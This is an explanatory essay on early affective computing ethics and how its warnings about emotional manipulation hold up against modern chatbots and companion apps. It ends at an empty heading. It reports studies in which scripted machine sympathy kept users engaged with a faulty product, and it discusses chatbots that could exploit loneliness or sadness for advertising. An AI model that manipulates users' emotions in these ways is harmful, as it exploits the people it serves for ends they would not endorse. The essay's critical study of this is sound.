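# Early affective computing ethics and emotional manipulation by conversational AI: what was predicted and what happened

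## Who the early writers were and how their predictions can be judged

Affective computing is the part of computer science that deals with emotion. It covers machines that detect what people feel, display feelings (real or not), or change people's moods. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in 1995. Over the next twenty years, a loose group of engineers, psychologists and philosophers wrote about how such machines might affect their users. One recurring worry was that the machines would manipulate users through their feelings.

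These early writers worked mostly from prototypes and thought experiments. Conversational AI, meaning software that converses in ordinary language, reached a mass public after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Companies now also sell companion apps, whose main attraction is an ongoing personal relationship with an AI character. Researchers can now check the old predictions against evidence about real products. This takes some care because the early writers disagreed with one another, often wrote loosely, and imagined machines that worked quite differently from today's.

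### Picard's report and book

Picard's *Affective Computing* (1995), a technical report of the MIT Media Laboratory, defined the subject as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her 1997 book of the same title narrowed the definition by adding that the computing must influence emotions "deliberately". The first definition would include a word processor that angers its users. The 1997 wording leaves it unclear how to classify a program that affects people's emotions without anyone having planned it.

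In the report, Picard sorted computers by whether they could perceive emotion and whether they could express it. Most machines of the time could do neither, which in Picard's view put them below a dog. The Macintosh, which showed a smiling face when the user put in a disk, could express emotion but not perceive it. A teaching program that noticed a pupil's frustration and slowed down would perceive emotion without needing to express it. A machine with both abilities would, she thought, make computing truly "personal". She left out a further ability, inducing emotion in the user, because she argued that computers and all other media already do this. She wrote that the open questions were "how deliberately, directly, and for what purpose?"

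A student asked Picard whether the whole subject was better left unexplored. She answered that she saw nothing wrong with computers that recognise or induce emotion. The worst result might be "emotion manipulation for malicious purposes", and she pointed out that cinema, music, marketing and politics already manipulated emotion for good and bad ends. In this first published list of dangers, Picard, the founder of the field, considered it much more sinister for a computer to act on emotions of its own, like HAL in the film *2001*, which kills its crewmates after it becomes afraid of disconnection. In a footnote she doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, but said that if she were a betting person she would wager that they would someday be better than humans at feigning them.

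Picard's 1997 book has a longer list of concerns in its fourth chapter, "Potential Concerns". Judging by the section titles listed by the bookseller TextbookRush, the chapter covers privacy, lie detection and the objectivity of computers, symmetry in communication, centralised control, computers that act emotionally, responsibility, computer rights and advice to designers. No section title mentions manipulation or attachment, but the sections may still discuss them. MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential* reports that one concern raised at her lecture on the book that December was that computers might learn to feign affect and "manipulate or deceive us". A month later, a reviewer in MIT Technology Review's *Thinking About Emotional Machines* (1998) credited her with knowing about the ethical dilemmas but thought the book did not treat them in any depth.

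### ELIZA and the groups that followed

The debate has a forerunner thirty years older than Picard's report. In *ELIZA*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that could hold a typed conversation in the manner of a psychotherapist. The program scans a sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling those parts into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program matches "you" and "me", drops the words before "you", swaps the pronouns and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with almost any verb in place of "hate". If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

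Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role for ELIZA because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a reason for asking. That assumption preserves the patient's "sense of being heard and understood". In Weizenbaum's account, users themselves supplied any insight they found in ELIZA.

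Weizenbaum's best-known evidence is an anecdote, which the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces through his writings. In 1967 he reported that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew what it was, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he had concluded that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". One request for privacy is weak evidence for that claim, since a person might also ask for privacy before writing in a diary. The project also found that the famous printed conversation with ELIZA differs from versions in the MIT archive, so Weizenbaum probably tidied it up. Nobody has identified the person who wrote the human side. The observation about his secretary remained influential nonetheless. In 1997 Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who became one of the field's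 chief critics, wrote of an "Eliza effect", the tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are.

After Picard's report, several groups worked in parallel. At Stanford University, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass studied how people behave towards computers and television. At MIT, Picard's student Jonathan Klein built a program in the late 1990s that offered sympathy to frustrated computer users. Tim Bickmore wrote a 2003 doctoral thesis on relational agents, computer characters designed to build a long-term social bond with their users. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), Reynolds and Picard argued that any system that senses emotion has its designer's ethical decisions built into it, starting with which emotions it will recognise and who may see the results. The group's public policy, MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments*,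 lists privacy, autonomy, calmness and informed consent as its near-term concerns, but not emotional dependence.

Other early writers worked on persuasion. In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander published ethical guidelines for persuasive technology, meaning technology designed to change what people think or do. The European Union funded HUMAINE, a research network on emotion and machines that ran from 2004 to 2007. One of its six themes was "emotion in communication and persuasion", according to *Humaine*, the project page of the Portuguese research group GAIPS. HUMAINE recruited philosophers and set up an ethics committee, which first met in Athens in 2006. Members kept writing about ethics after the funding ended. *The Ethical Distinctiveness of Emotion-Oriented Technology* (Goldie, Döring and Cowie, 2011) discusses four long-term issues.

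The sharpest criticism came from outside engineering. The psychologist Roddy Cowie surveyed it from within the field in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, a handbook chapter of about 2013. Robert Sparrow in 2002, and later Mark Coeckelbergh, made the most general charge, that affective machines inherently deceive people because they seem to have feelings they lack. Turkle worried in 2010 that "the seductions of the robotic" would draw people away from friends and family. Marco Guerini and Oliviero Stock feared in 2005 that a machine with endless patience, no conscience and skill with emotion might become an almost irresistible persuader. Cowie complained that the arguments often concerned what people imagine an emotional computer to be like rather than anything engineers could build. He added that these might still be the most important arguments for the future of the discipline.

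### The media equation

Many of these worries depend on the psychological claim that a machine's display of feeling can move people even when they know the machine has no feelings. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that this knowledge makes little difference. They wrote that "media equal real life", meaning that people respond to computers, television and other media by the same social and natural rules they follow with real people and places.

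The researchers behind the claim took a well-established finding about how people treat each other, put a computer in the place of one of the people, and ran the experiment again. For example, people are more polite about someone's performance when that person asks for the assessment than when a third party does. Participants likewise rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked the questions than when a different one did. By 1996 Reeves and Nass counted thirty-five studies of this general type, on subjects ranging from the personalities of cartoon characters to interfaces that flatter.

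Their explanation was evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell simulations from people. On this account, people can respond socially to a machine without holding a false belief about it. Participants in the experiments did not think they were treating computers socially, and often considered it unreasonable to do so. They conceded that people can think their way out of the response, as frightened viewers do by repeating that it is only a movie. But this takes effort, and it tends to lapse when people are tired or distracted. If this explanation is right, a notice telling users that they are talking to a program would protect them only weakly, since most already know this.

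In 2003, an experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz put a limit on the claim. They pointed out in *Media Inequality in Conversation* that earlier work had relied mostly on questionnaires and on behaviour other than conversation. They had 130 students exchange typed messages with a partner about how to rank twelve items, including a flashlight and a mirror, by their usefulness to someone stranded in a desert. Every student received replies from the same computer scripts, but the experimenters told some of them that the partner was a computer program and the others that it was a student in the next room.

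| What the researchers measured | Partner described as a program | Partner described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds spent per comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Remarks about the relationship, hostile ones included, per conversation | 2.8 | 11.9 |

Students who believed their partner was human complimented the partner, disclosed things about themselves and asked for the partner's opinion roughly four times as often as the other students did. Two readers who did not know the instructions could tell from the transcripts, 78.7 per cent of the time, whether a student believed the partner was human. The replies came from the same scripts, so the students' belief alone must have made the difference.

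The result contradicts the media equation's claim that people treat machines as they treat people. It is weaker evidence against the claim that people still respond socially in some ways when they know their partner is a machine, and most of the early warnings need only that weaker claim. Even the students who thought they were talking to a program made some statements about the relationship. Shechtman and Horowitz also measured what people put into a conversation, not how much the replies affected them, and the scripted replies were about things like flashlights. A person may put little into a conversation with a machine and still take comfort from it, but testing this would require experiments in which the machine offers comfort.

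### Influence and manipulation

The word "manipulation" was contentious from the start. In *Affective computing*, Picard (2003) answered objections that her colleague Eva Hudlicka had written as devil's advocate. One was that emotions are so private that any attempt to detect them, let alone manipulate them, is the "ultimate breach of ethics", and that users would never accept it.

Picard replied with the example of a boss who shouts at an employee. The employee does nothing wrong by noticing his anger or by giving him news that calms him down, she argued, because he is shouting at the employee directly and plainly wants a response. She allowed that the answers "might be more complex" if the employee had detected his anger secretly and had "nefarious purposes" in trying to change it. People alter moods all the time in ways that almost everyone approves of, such as playing music to cheer up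 a friend, eating chocolate, or exercising. She agreed that unscrupulous uses exist, such as misleading customers and soothing away useful emotions.

The core of this defence is sound, but some of its examples do not support it. People who eat chocolate or go for a run are changing their own mood by choice, which nobody objects to. Only the examples of the friend and the boss involve one person influencing another's feelings. Picard also used "manipulate" for both harmless and harmful acts, which makes it hard to say what the critics had got wrong. Two separate terms are clearer. Emotional influence is any change, welcome or not, that one party causes in another's feelings. Emotional manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement for an end that the person would not endorse.

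Picard's two marks of wrongdoing, secrecy and bad purpose, fit this definition only partly. Secrecy can bypass a person's judgement, but people also give in to flattery that they recognise as flattery. Cowie used a broader idea from political philosophy, procedural independence, which means freedom from whatever undermines a person's ability to reflect and decide rationally. He also cited a principle from two HUMAINE philosophers, Holger Baumann and Sabine Döring, that emotion-oriented systems should do nothing that their users "do not or cannot endorse". Bad purpose is harder to identify in a commercial program than in the employee in Picard's story, who has a motive. The program may simply serve a company's interest in longer conversations, without anyone at the company having chosen the words that do so.

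### What a language model adds

Today's conversational AI usually rests on a large language model. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers in a mathematical function until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next in a vast body of text. To produce a reply, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model at this stage will continue any kind of writing, rude or helpful. Developers then apply preference training, which makes the model produce more of the replies that people rate highly. In a common version, people compare pairs of replies to the same message, and developers use their choices to build a second model that scores replies. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A model can also make these comparisons instead of people.

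Weizenbaum could find the rule in ELIZA's script that produced a given line. A language model has no such rule. It picks up sympathetic phrases from the human writing in its training text, and they become more frequent if raters prefer them. Most of the early writers pictured a designer who decided what the machine would do about a user's sadness. ChatGPT resembles ELIZA superficially, in that both hold typed conversations, but OpenAI did not have to adopt that form. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay that looks back from ChatGPT to Weizenbaum, suggests that the company probably chose a chatbot because the underlying system could take on personas.

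### Three kinds of prediction and four verdicts

Picard's 1995 report contains three kinds of statement about the future. Her remark that affective computing might be used for malicious manipulation is a warning about what could happen. Her bet that computers will one day feign emotion better than humans is a forecast of what will happen. Her reply to the student, that emotional manipulation is already commonplace and so is no reason to hold back, is a reassurance. A single passage can contain more than one kind, as that reply does. Statements made for the sake of argument should be judged separately. Hudlicka's objection includes a forecast that users would reject emotion-sensing computers, but she wrote it to present the critics' view, so if the forecast failed, that would count against their position rather than her foresight.

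| Verdict | For a warning or forecast | For a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The thing happened, roughly in the way the writer described | The thing stayed rare or harmless in wide use |
| Held by a different route | The thing happened through another mechanism | The thing stayed rare for a reason the writer did not give |
| Failed | Wide use gave it every chance to happen, and it did not | The thing happened |
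| Untested | Evidence is missing, or measures something else | Evidence is missing, or measures something else |

Some predictions are too vague to judge fairly. In a 1966 paper quoted in *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, Weizenbaum observed how easily a program creates an illusion of understanding and added, "A certain danger lurks there." Almost any bad outcome involving a chatbot would seem to confirm that warning. A warning deserves more credit the more it specified about who would do the harm, how, and to whom. A writer who named the wrong mechanism may still have said more than one who named none. A forecast without a date, such as Picard's wager about "someday", can come true but can hardly ever be proved wrong.

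The predictions are also hard to judge because advertisers and politicians manipulated people's feelings long before computers did, as Picard repeatedly pointed out. A case of a chatbot exploiting someone's loneliness shows that the warning was about something real, but showing that the chatbot made matters worse requires a comparison with other media, human company or no company at all.

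## Reading the user's emotions

Influencing someone's feelings is easier if you know what they are. Early affective computing researchers put much of their effort into recognizing emotions, and they expected machines to do this mainly by measuring the body. They attached sensors to skin, pointed cameras at faces and built a computer mouse that registered how hard its user squeezed it. People now simply type to a chatbot that they have had a terrible week. Most of the early warnings about emotion reading concerned sensors, so they need some reinterpretation before they can be compared with what chatbots do.

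### From body signals to a named emotion

Picard set out the method in her 1997 book. She wrote that only the person who has a feeling can fully recognise it, and that a computer, like any outsider, has to infer it from expressions, behaviour and the situation. Most of her tools came from ordinary pattern recognition. Researchers record signals from people in known emotional states and reduce each recording to a few numbers, such as average pulse rate or how often the skin's conductance jumps. A program called a classifier learns which combinations of numbers go with which state, then picks the state that best fits each new recording. Picard reported wide agreement that no single signal would be enough, since a person's heart can race from fear, joy or climbing stairs.

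She set the modest standard that a computer should recognise emotions about as well as another person would, which means better than chance but with mistakes. She thought this easier than recognising thoughts because there are far fewer emotions to choose from, and remarked that a game of charades limited to emotions would mostly be too easy to be fun. She expected machines to do better than people in one respect, because a wearable computer could follow its owner's heart rate and muscle tension all day, which no friend can do.

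Much of the work at MIT went into sensors that people might tolerate. *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) described glasses that detected facial muscle movements, such as a brow furrowed "in confusion or interest". Picard's group also fitted a car with sensors to measure a driver's breathing, muscle tension, skin conductance and blood volume. Slides by Picard (2005) show software that recognised six facial movements from video, and a "Learning Companion" that monitored students for the frustration and boredom that may come before they give up.

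### Eight emotions, one person

The group's best-known test challenged a view then common among psychologists, that signals from the body show how aroused people are but not which emotion they feel. In *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (2001), Picard, Vyzas and Healey studied a single person who, each day for several weeks, deliberately brought on eight states in turn, including anger, hatred, joy, reverence, romantic love, platonic love and a neutral state. Four sensors recorded muscle tension, skin conductance, blood volume pulse and breathing. The best classifier identified the right state 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. It could also distinguish equally arousing emotions that differed in pleasantness, which the psychologists' view did not allow for.

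Recordings of different emotions on the same day tended to be more alike than recordings of the same emotion on different days, so Monday's anger might look more like Monday's joy than like Tuesday's anger. The researchers had to design new features and algorithms to correct for this.

Picard warned in 2003 against concluding that computers could recognise people's emotions with 80 per cent accuracy. The classifier behind that figure only had to choose among eight answers, one of which was always right. She compared it to the first speech recognisers, which could identify eight spoken digits but were far from following ordinary speech. Emotion recognition also has a problem that speech recognition does not, because many emotional states have no name. Picard borrowed a comparison from the psychologist Jerome Kagan, that people have words for tornadoes and blizzards but not for the weather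 on most afternoons. She expected machines to do well with the emotional equivalent of storms and poorly with the rest.

Another experiment came closer to everyday feelings. Volunteers solved easy visual puzzles as fast as they could for a chance at $100, while the experimenters made the computer mouse appear to stick at random moments. For each volunteer, a program learned to distinguish these episodes from normal operation using only skin conductance and blood volume. The programs did significantly better than chance for 21 of the 24 volunteers. They detected only that the mouse had stuck, and the researchers assumed that this was usually frustrating.

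Members of the group were careful about such distinctions in public. In The Washington Times (2004), Picard's doctoral student Carson Reynolds cautioned against saying that a computer sees emotion as a human might. Picard later told EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, "We are not detecting your feelings or your conscious experience". Her group instead detected signals that an emotion might have altered.

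### Sensing people who have not agreed to it

The researchers knew that people might not want computers to read their emotions. In a 2000 article, Picard reported asking nine regular users of a large software package how they would like to give it emotional feedback. Five wanted a button, and four wanted something to hit or squeeze. Nobody chose a camera, and only one person chose a microphone to detect stress. Nine people are too few to be conclusive, but Picard took the result seriously and argued that users should decide whether, when and how to communicate their feelings. She liked that people wearing the expression glasses could still keep a "poker face".

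In 2004 Reynolds and Picard drew attention to a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, for a system to recognise emotional states. One stated purpose was the "Detection of Criminal Intent", and DARPA favoured technologies that worked without people's consent or knowledge.

Davis, one of Picard's students, tried to read people's emotions through an ordinary computer mouse without telling them in *Eliciting and detecting affect in covert and ethically sensitive situations* (2005). The speed and acceleration of the mouse rose and fell with how aroused people were, but Davis found no link between its path and whether their feelings were good or bad. A company using this method could have learned that a customer was worked up, but not whether the customer was delighted or furious. In a separate experiment on guilt, Davis found that overall skin activity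 while people reflected on what they had done correlated with how guilty they felt. He suggested that this period of reflection might provide information useful for lie detection that recordings of the lie itself would miss.

Reynolds (2005) asked in his doctoral thesis what happens when emotion readings go to an opponent. He built three situations in which the two sides' interests conflicted:

- In a quiz, participants did a tedious task and could earn more by claiming to have solved more problems than they had.
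- In a job interview, some candidates hid or distorted information. Interviewers earned a reward for hiring honest candidates, and candidates earned one for being hired.
- In a simple game like poker, participants played against someone who had extra information about their emotions or about the state of the game.

Reynolds predicted that people whose emotional signals reached the opponent would perform worse, and would judge the system's ethics differently from people using a comparable system without sensing. The results were less clear-cut, and he described "a complex situation" in which people's ethical judgements depended heavily on the context in which they met the system. The thesis is therefore better evidence about what people find acceptable than about how much harm sensing does. Its design was still ahead of its time, because most researchers in the field were studying systems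 meant to help their users.

Participants in Reynolds's experiments could easily tell that they faced an opponent. People who confide in a chatbot usually think it is on their side, but the company that runs it may have interests of its own.

### Cameras in shops and schools

Emotion sensors did come into use outside the laboratory, and cameras spread most widely. Greene describes 2019 as a turning point in *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (2020), written for the Partnership on AI. Shops were using software that estimated shoppers' moods to choose which advertisements to display. Schools were using similar software to measure pupils' joy and engagement, and employers were using it to assess applicants in automated video interviews and to monitor the expressions of customer service staff. These people often had little say, since a job applicant who shows no emotion, for example,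 may get a low score.

Many people disliked the idea of having their emotions read. In one American survey that Greene cites, 15 per cent of respondents found it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people react to public advertisements, and 54 per cent did not. Greene points out that they may have objected to being identified rather than to having their emotions read. A British survey gave a clearer result, with only 4 per cent approving of employers who analyse candidates' faces for personality and mood.

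The scientific case against these products became prominent the same year. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions and questioned whether the expressions are universal. In Greene's summary, they concluded that there are "insurmountable difficulties" in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl and other people seldom do. But people also scowl when they concentrate or when the sun is in their eyes, and many angry people keep their faces still, so making software better at detecting scowls doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting anger.

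Barrett's criticism applies more to the commercial products than to Picard's original programme. Picard's 1997 book reported the psychologist Paul Ekman's view that six basic emotions each have a distinctive, universal facial expression, but she noted that other researchers disputed the existence of basic emotions. She proposed studying individuals before looking for patterns common to everyone, and she wanted to use several signals at once. Gratch observes in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* that many commercial tools are instead based on the assumption that a face, a voice or a body signal accurately reveals what someone feels.

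Other critics doubted the whole approach. Boehner, DePaula and colleagues (2007), in *How emotion is made and measured*, had already complained that affective computing treats emotion as another kind of information, stored inside a person in separate units. Stark and Hoey, in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), argued that nobody should simply trust computer scientists who say their models of emotion reveal the truth about what people feel. If these critics are right, better cameras will not solve the problem. Some engineers now hope to improve accuracy by training software on one person's usual expressions, which is close to what Picard did with her single volunteer.

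### Feelings put into words

Early researchers did not think computers could get much emotion out of text. Picard wrote in 2000 that few of the emotions people show while typing come through in their e-mails, unless the writer is a gifted poet or takes great care. In some studies of emotion in speech, researchers obscured the words to isolate the tone of voice. Human listeners then identified the right emotion, out of about eight, only about 60 per cent of the time. Picard did remark in passing that users might one day describe their feelings in their own words, by speaking or typing, if natural language processing became good enough. In 2003 she suggested that a computer could supplement its sensors by occasionally asking, "hey, how's it going?"

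Chatbots now read users' emotions mostly from their words. A language model needs no separate emotion detector to do this. In the human writing from which it learned, the replies to "my father died on Tuesday" tend to be quite different from the replies to "I got the job". To predict such replies well, the model has to pick up regularities that connect events with feelings. A developer can also instruct it to label a message as sad or angry.

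What a user writes can reveal much more about their emotions than a sensor can. Davis's mouse could register that a person was agitated. A user who writes "my sister isn't speaking to me and it's my fault" discloses the likely emotion, its cause and the other person involved, and a chatbot can ask for more. Picard's 1997 definition of emotion recognition covered this by including "reasoning about an emotion-generating situation" as well as observing expressions, but most of the laboratory work she described was on expressions.

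Tests of language models suggest that they reason well about emotional situations. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), the psychologists Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests. The questions ask, for example, what a person in a short story probably feels or how that person could best handle the feeling. The models answered 81 per cent correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for people in the original validation studies. The models dated from 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them. But each test story contains all the information needed to answer the question, and each question has a predetermined correct answer. A real user may leave out the important part, joke about it or lie. High scores make it likely that a chatbot will understand a user who explains a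 problem, but they are much weaker evidence that it will notice what a user is hiding.

Spoken conversation restores some of the older ways of reading emotion. A system that transcribes speech before passing it to a language model loses the tone of voice, but a model that receives the audio can use a sigh or a tremble along with the words. The objection to reading faces also applies to voices, because grief, cold weather or a bad telephone line can make a voice sound shaky.

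People can hide their emotions to some extent when they type, because they choose what to write. They have less control over what a company infers from their messages, especially when the company can compare months of them.

### Advertising and distress

Warnings about emotion data kept focusing on the body. Privacy International's *Affective computing provides new frontier in user manipulation* summarises a 2016 article that expected devices with facial, vocal and biometric sensors to analyse and influence their owners' feelings. *Physiological Data* (2024) describes how a company could combine variations in heart rate with a person's browsing to learn, without consent, how the person privately feels about what is on the screen. It still presents this as a potential future abuse. Mohammad (2021) also considered text analysis, and warned that governments or campaigns could use automatic emotion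 recognition to suppress dissidents and manipulate voters.

Meta has been unusually open about using conversations for advertising. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who had chatted about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not show advertisements based on conversations about subjects including religion, politics, health and sexual orientation. The list did not include loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship.

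Meta feeds what people tell its chatbot into its advertising. Its announcement does not confirm the further suspicion that companies aim advertisements at chatbot users who are feeling low. Such targeting would be hard to detect from outside. An advertising system that learns from purchases could detect that people who use certain phrases tend to buy certain things soon afterwards. It might then exploit sadness without anyone at the company labelling users as sad.

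Companies also look for signs of distress so they can respond to them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was more than a million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. In August 2025, it had said that it might refer threats against other people to the police after human review, but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

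Ten years earlier, after Picard briefed congressional staff, the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity had raised questions about monitoring people at risk of suicide and about giving police and insurers access to emotion data. The Center was thinking of Picard's sensors, but its questions also apply closely to OpenAI's decisions. A system that can identify suicidal users to offer them a helpline number could also identify lonely users to sell them a subscription, and users cannot check which a company is doing.

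### How the warnings fared

Early writers warned that people's emotions would be read without their agreement, and with cameras this happened roughly as they described. Companies and schools used emotion-reading software on people who had little choice, although the software often could not do what its makers claimed. An applicant who lost a job because of a wrong reading may have been worse off than if the software had been accurate.

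The warning that machines would collect intimate knowledge of people's feelings came true for conversational AI, but through what users tell chatbots rather than through sensors. The critics whom Hudlicka spoke for had predicted that users would never accept computers that detect emotion. Surveys suggest they were right that people dislike having a camera read their emotions, but they did not foresee that huge numbers of people would volunteer their feelings to a chatbot.

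The more serious warning, that someone would use the readings against the person, remains mostly untested for chatbots. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that someone who can recognise emotions accurately can check them before and after an attempt at manipulation to see whether it worked. On this argument, fixing the errors that critics complain about makes manipulation easier. A chatbot can check more easily than a camera in a shop, since the user's next message often shows how they reacted to the last reply. Picard wanted people to be able to switch off the sensor and carry on with what they were doing, but a chatbot's user cannot stop supplying words without ending the conversation.

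## Machine sympathy and whether people see through it

In 1998 Picard's student Jonathan Klein tested whether a program could comfort upset users with simulated empathy, meaning words that signal understanding and concern whether or not the program feels anything. His program could not fix anything, and it had no face or voice. People who used it after a frustrating game went on to play the game again for much longer than people who did not. Klein and Picard were both pleased and worried by the result. They reassured readers that people would soon see through sympathy that came without help.

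### The rigged game

Klein's *Computer Response to User Frustration* (1999), the master's thesis that describes the experiment, starts from the complaint that software designers try to prevent or repair faults but don't address the user's feelings. Klein argued that a frustrated user has two problems, the fault and the frustration, and that the frustration makes it harder to concentrate and find a way around the fault. He based his remedy on active listening, a technique therapists use in which the listener restates what the person seems to be feeling and checks that this is right.

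The experiment had 70 participants, most of them MIT undergraduates, who thought they were testing an early version of a web game. Each received $10 and a chance to win $100 for a high score. They had five minutes to steer a character around a maze and collect treasure. To make them care about the result, the instructions told them that the game rewarded intelligence more than reflexes and that they were competing against students from MIT and Harvard.

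For 36 of the players, the game froze nine times, for a total of 81 seconds, while the clock kept running. The freezes came closer together towards the end, and players often reported that they could see valuable treasure but not reach it. The screen gave a slow internet connection as the cause, although the game ran entirely on the computer in front of them.

The players then answered one of three versions of an on-screen questionnaire. One asked about things like the size of the game's character and not about the players' feelings. Another let them vent by asking about the delays and their emotions and giving them a box to write in, but it did not respond to what they said. In the third, they interacted with CASPER, Klein's sympathetic program. Klein gave all three the same chatty tone and made them about equally long, so that friendliness or a longer rest could not explain a difference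 between the versions.

CASPER asked players to rate their frustration from 0 to 10 and worded its reply to match. It told a player who answered 8 that they seemed to have felt "terribly frustrated", then asked, "Is that about right?" Clicking "No" brought up an apology and a chance to correct the rating. Clicking "Yes" brought up an expression of empathy ("That must feel lousy") and one of sympathy, in which "this computer" apologised for its part in the bad experience. The whole exchange was six or eight short lines of text.

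Finally, everyone played the game again, with no delays and no prize. They had to play for three minutes and could then stop at any time, up to a limit of twenty minutes. Klein had deliberately made the game dull, and he expected people who were still frustrated to quit early, as they might cut short a meeting with someone who had annoyed them. He trusted this measure more than the players' own reports, because people often misjudge their feelings or hide them to save face.

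### What the playing times show

| Version of the questions (delayed players only) | Players | Mean time in second game | Players who reached the 20-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 12 | 967 seconds | 5 |
| Feelings ignored | 12 | 698 seconds | 3 |
| Venting only | 12 | 540 seconds | 0 |

Delayed players who had used CASPER kept playing about four and a half minutes longer than those whose feelings the computer had ignored, and seven minutes longer than those who could only vent. The time limit cut off five of the CASPER users, so the real difference may have been larger. Players who vented stopped sooner on average than those whose feelings were ignored, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

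With only twelve delayed players in each group, one or two people with a free afternoon could noticeably shift an average. The main tests in the thesis combine delayed and undelayed players, giving groups of about 23, and their results make chance an unlikely explanation for CASPER's advantage. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) reports that the advantage was also significant among the delayed players alone. The person running each session knew which version the player would get, which can bias an experiment, but read from a fixed script and stayed outside the room.

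However, players who had used CASPER did not report less frustration or more satisfaction than the others. Klein attributed this to self-reports being unreliable, but he had relied on the same questionnaire to show that the delays frustrated people. He had also predicted that CASPER's users would score more points per minute if they were calmer and could concentrate better, but they did not.

The experiment therefore leaves some doubt about why people stayed. They may have felt calmer, as Klein believed. They may also have felt friendlier towards the computer, or thought it rude to leave after an apology, the sort of politeness to machines that Reeves and Nass had described. CASPER also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen. They had less to be upset about, so goodwill explains their longer play at least as well as relief does.

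Contrary to Klein's expectation, delayed players spent longer on the second game than undelayed players, averaging 735 seconds compared with 545. He called this a rebound effect, because the second game was a pleasant improvement for people who had suffered the delays, while everyone else was playing the same dull game again. The playing times therefore cannot show which group was more frustrated, and the experiment does not show how much of the frustration caused by the delays CASPER removed. The safer conclusion is that a few lines of ready-made sympathy led people to spend more time with a product that had just worked badly, which is enough to matter to anyone worried about manipulation.

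### "Computational Prozac"

Klein recommended the technique in one chapter of his thesis and warned against it in the next. Microsoft had released its Windows NT 4.0 operating system with serious faults, and Klein imagined a repair package that would also ask users how they felt, apologise and, with their permission, send their comments to the company. He called CASPER's method "extremely cheap" and predicted that people would like a faulty product better with such a program than without one.

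He was troubled that his experiment had relied on deception. Players knew they had answered some questions, but hardly any seem to have realised that the questions were meant to change how they felt. If software could do this without arousing suspicion, he wrote, it would be "a kind of mind control". The players' behaviour changed without any matching change in what they said about themselves, which weakens the claim that CASPER made them feel better but makes the worry about unnoticed influence more serious.

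Klein also thought frustration can be useful because it gives people the energy to confront a company that sold them a bad product and demand their money back. A program that soothed them too early might act as "computational Prozac", protecting the manufacturer from complaints at the customer's expense. He imagined politicians using the same method to calm angry voters. Soothing customers this way would be emotional manipulation in the full sense, because they would not endorse losing a refund in exchange for feeling better.

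His remaining commercial worry was that companies with a cheap way of calming customers would have less reason to make good products. In 2000, Picard reported a conversation that supported this worry. A visitor from a large computer firm told her that customers who had a problem and received good support were more likely to buy the brand again than customers who had no problem. She found this disturbing because companies already tended to rush out products that were "barely 80 percent debugged". However, good support usually includes solving the problem, so the firm's finding is weak evidence about the effect of sympathy alone.

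### Why they expected people to wise up

Klein and Picard both thought the danger would limit itself. Klein wrote that people are experts in social relationships and would soon find such a strategy disingenuous. A manufacturer that issued one poor product after another, each with a wonderful apology, would get a reputation for trying to "pull a fast one". Picard asked whether CASPER's technique would succeed repeatedly and answered, "Probably not." She compared it to a customer service agent who always listens sympathetically but never solves anything, and wrote that the customer "would wise up quickly".

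Neither of them had tested this. Each player met CASPER only once, and Klein left repeated use as a question for later research, along with whether the method would work on people who knew about it in advance. Their confidence rested on the analogy with human relationships. The analogy is reasonable, but it depends on the customer being able to see that nothing has improved. A customer can tell when a printer is still broken, but someone who gets comforting but bad advice about a quarrel may never find out that it was bad.

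Each of them also allowed for an exception. Klein feared that improving programs might postpone the moment of disillusion "toward infinity". Picard thought sympathy might keep working if it came from a "virtual friend", because people value a friend's support even when the friend cannot solve their problems. She did not expect virtual friends to be ready for sale soon, but companies now sell them as companion apps. Today's chatbots are far more fluent than CASPER, and many people confide in them as they would in a friend, so the two exceptions cover much of what people now use. The original reassurance applies most directly to automated customer service.

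### Sympathy from customer service chatbots

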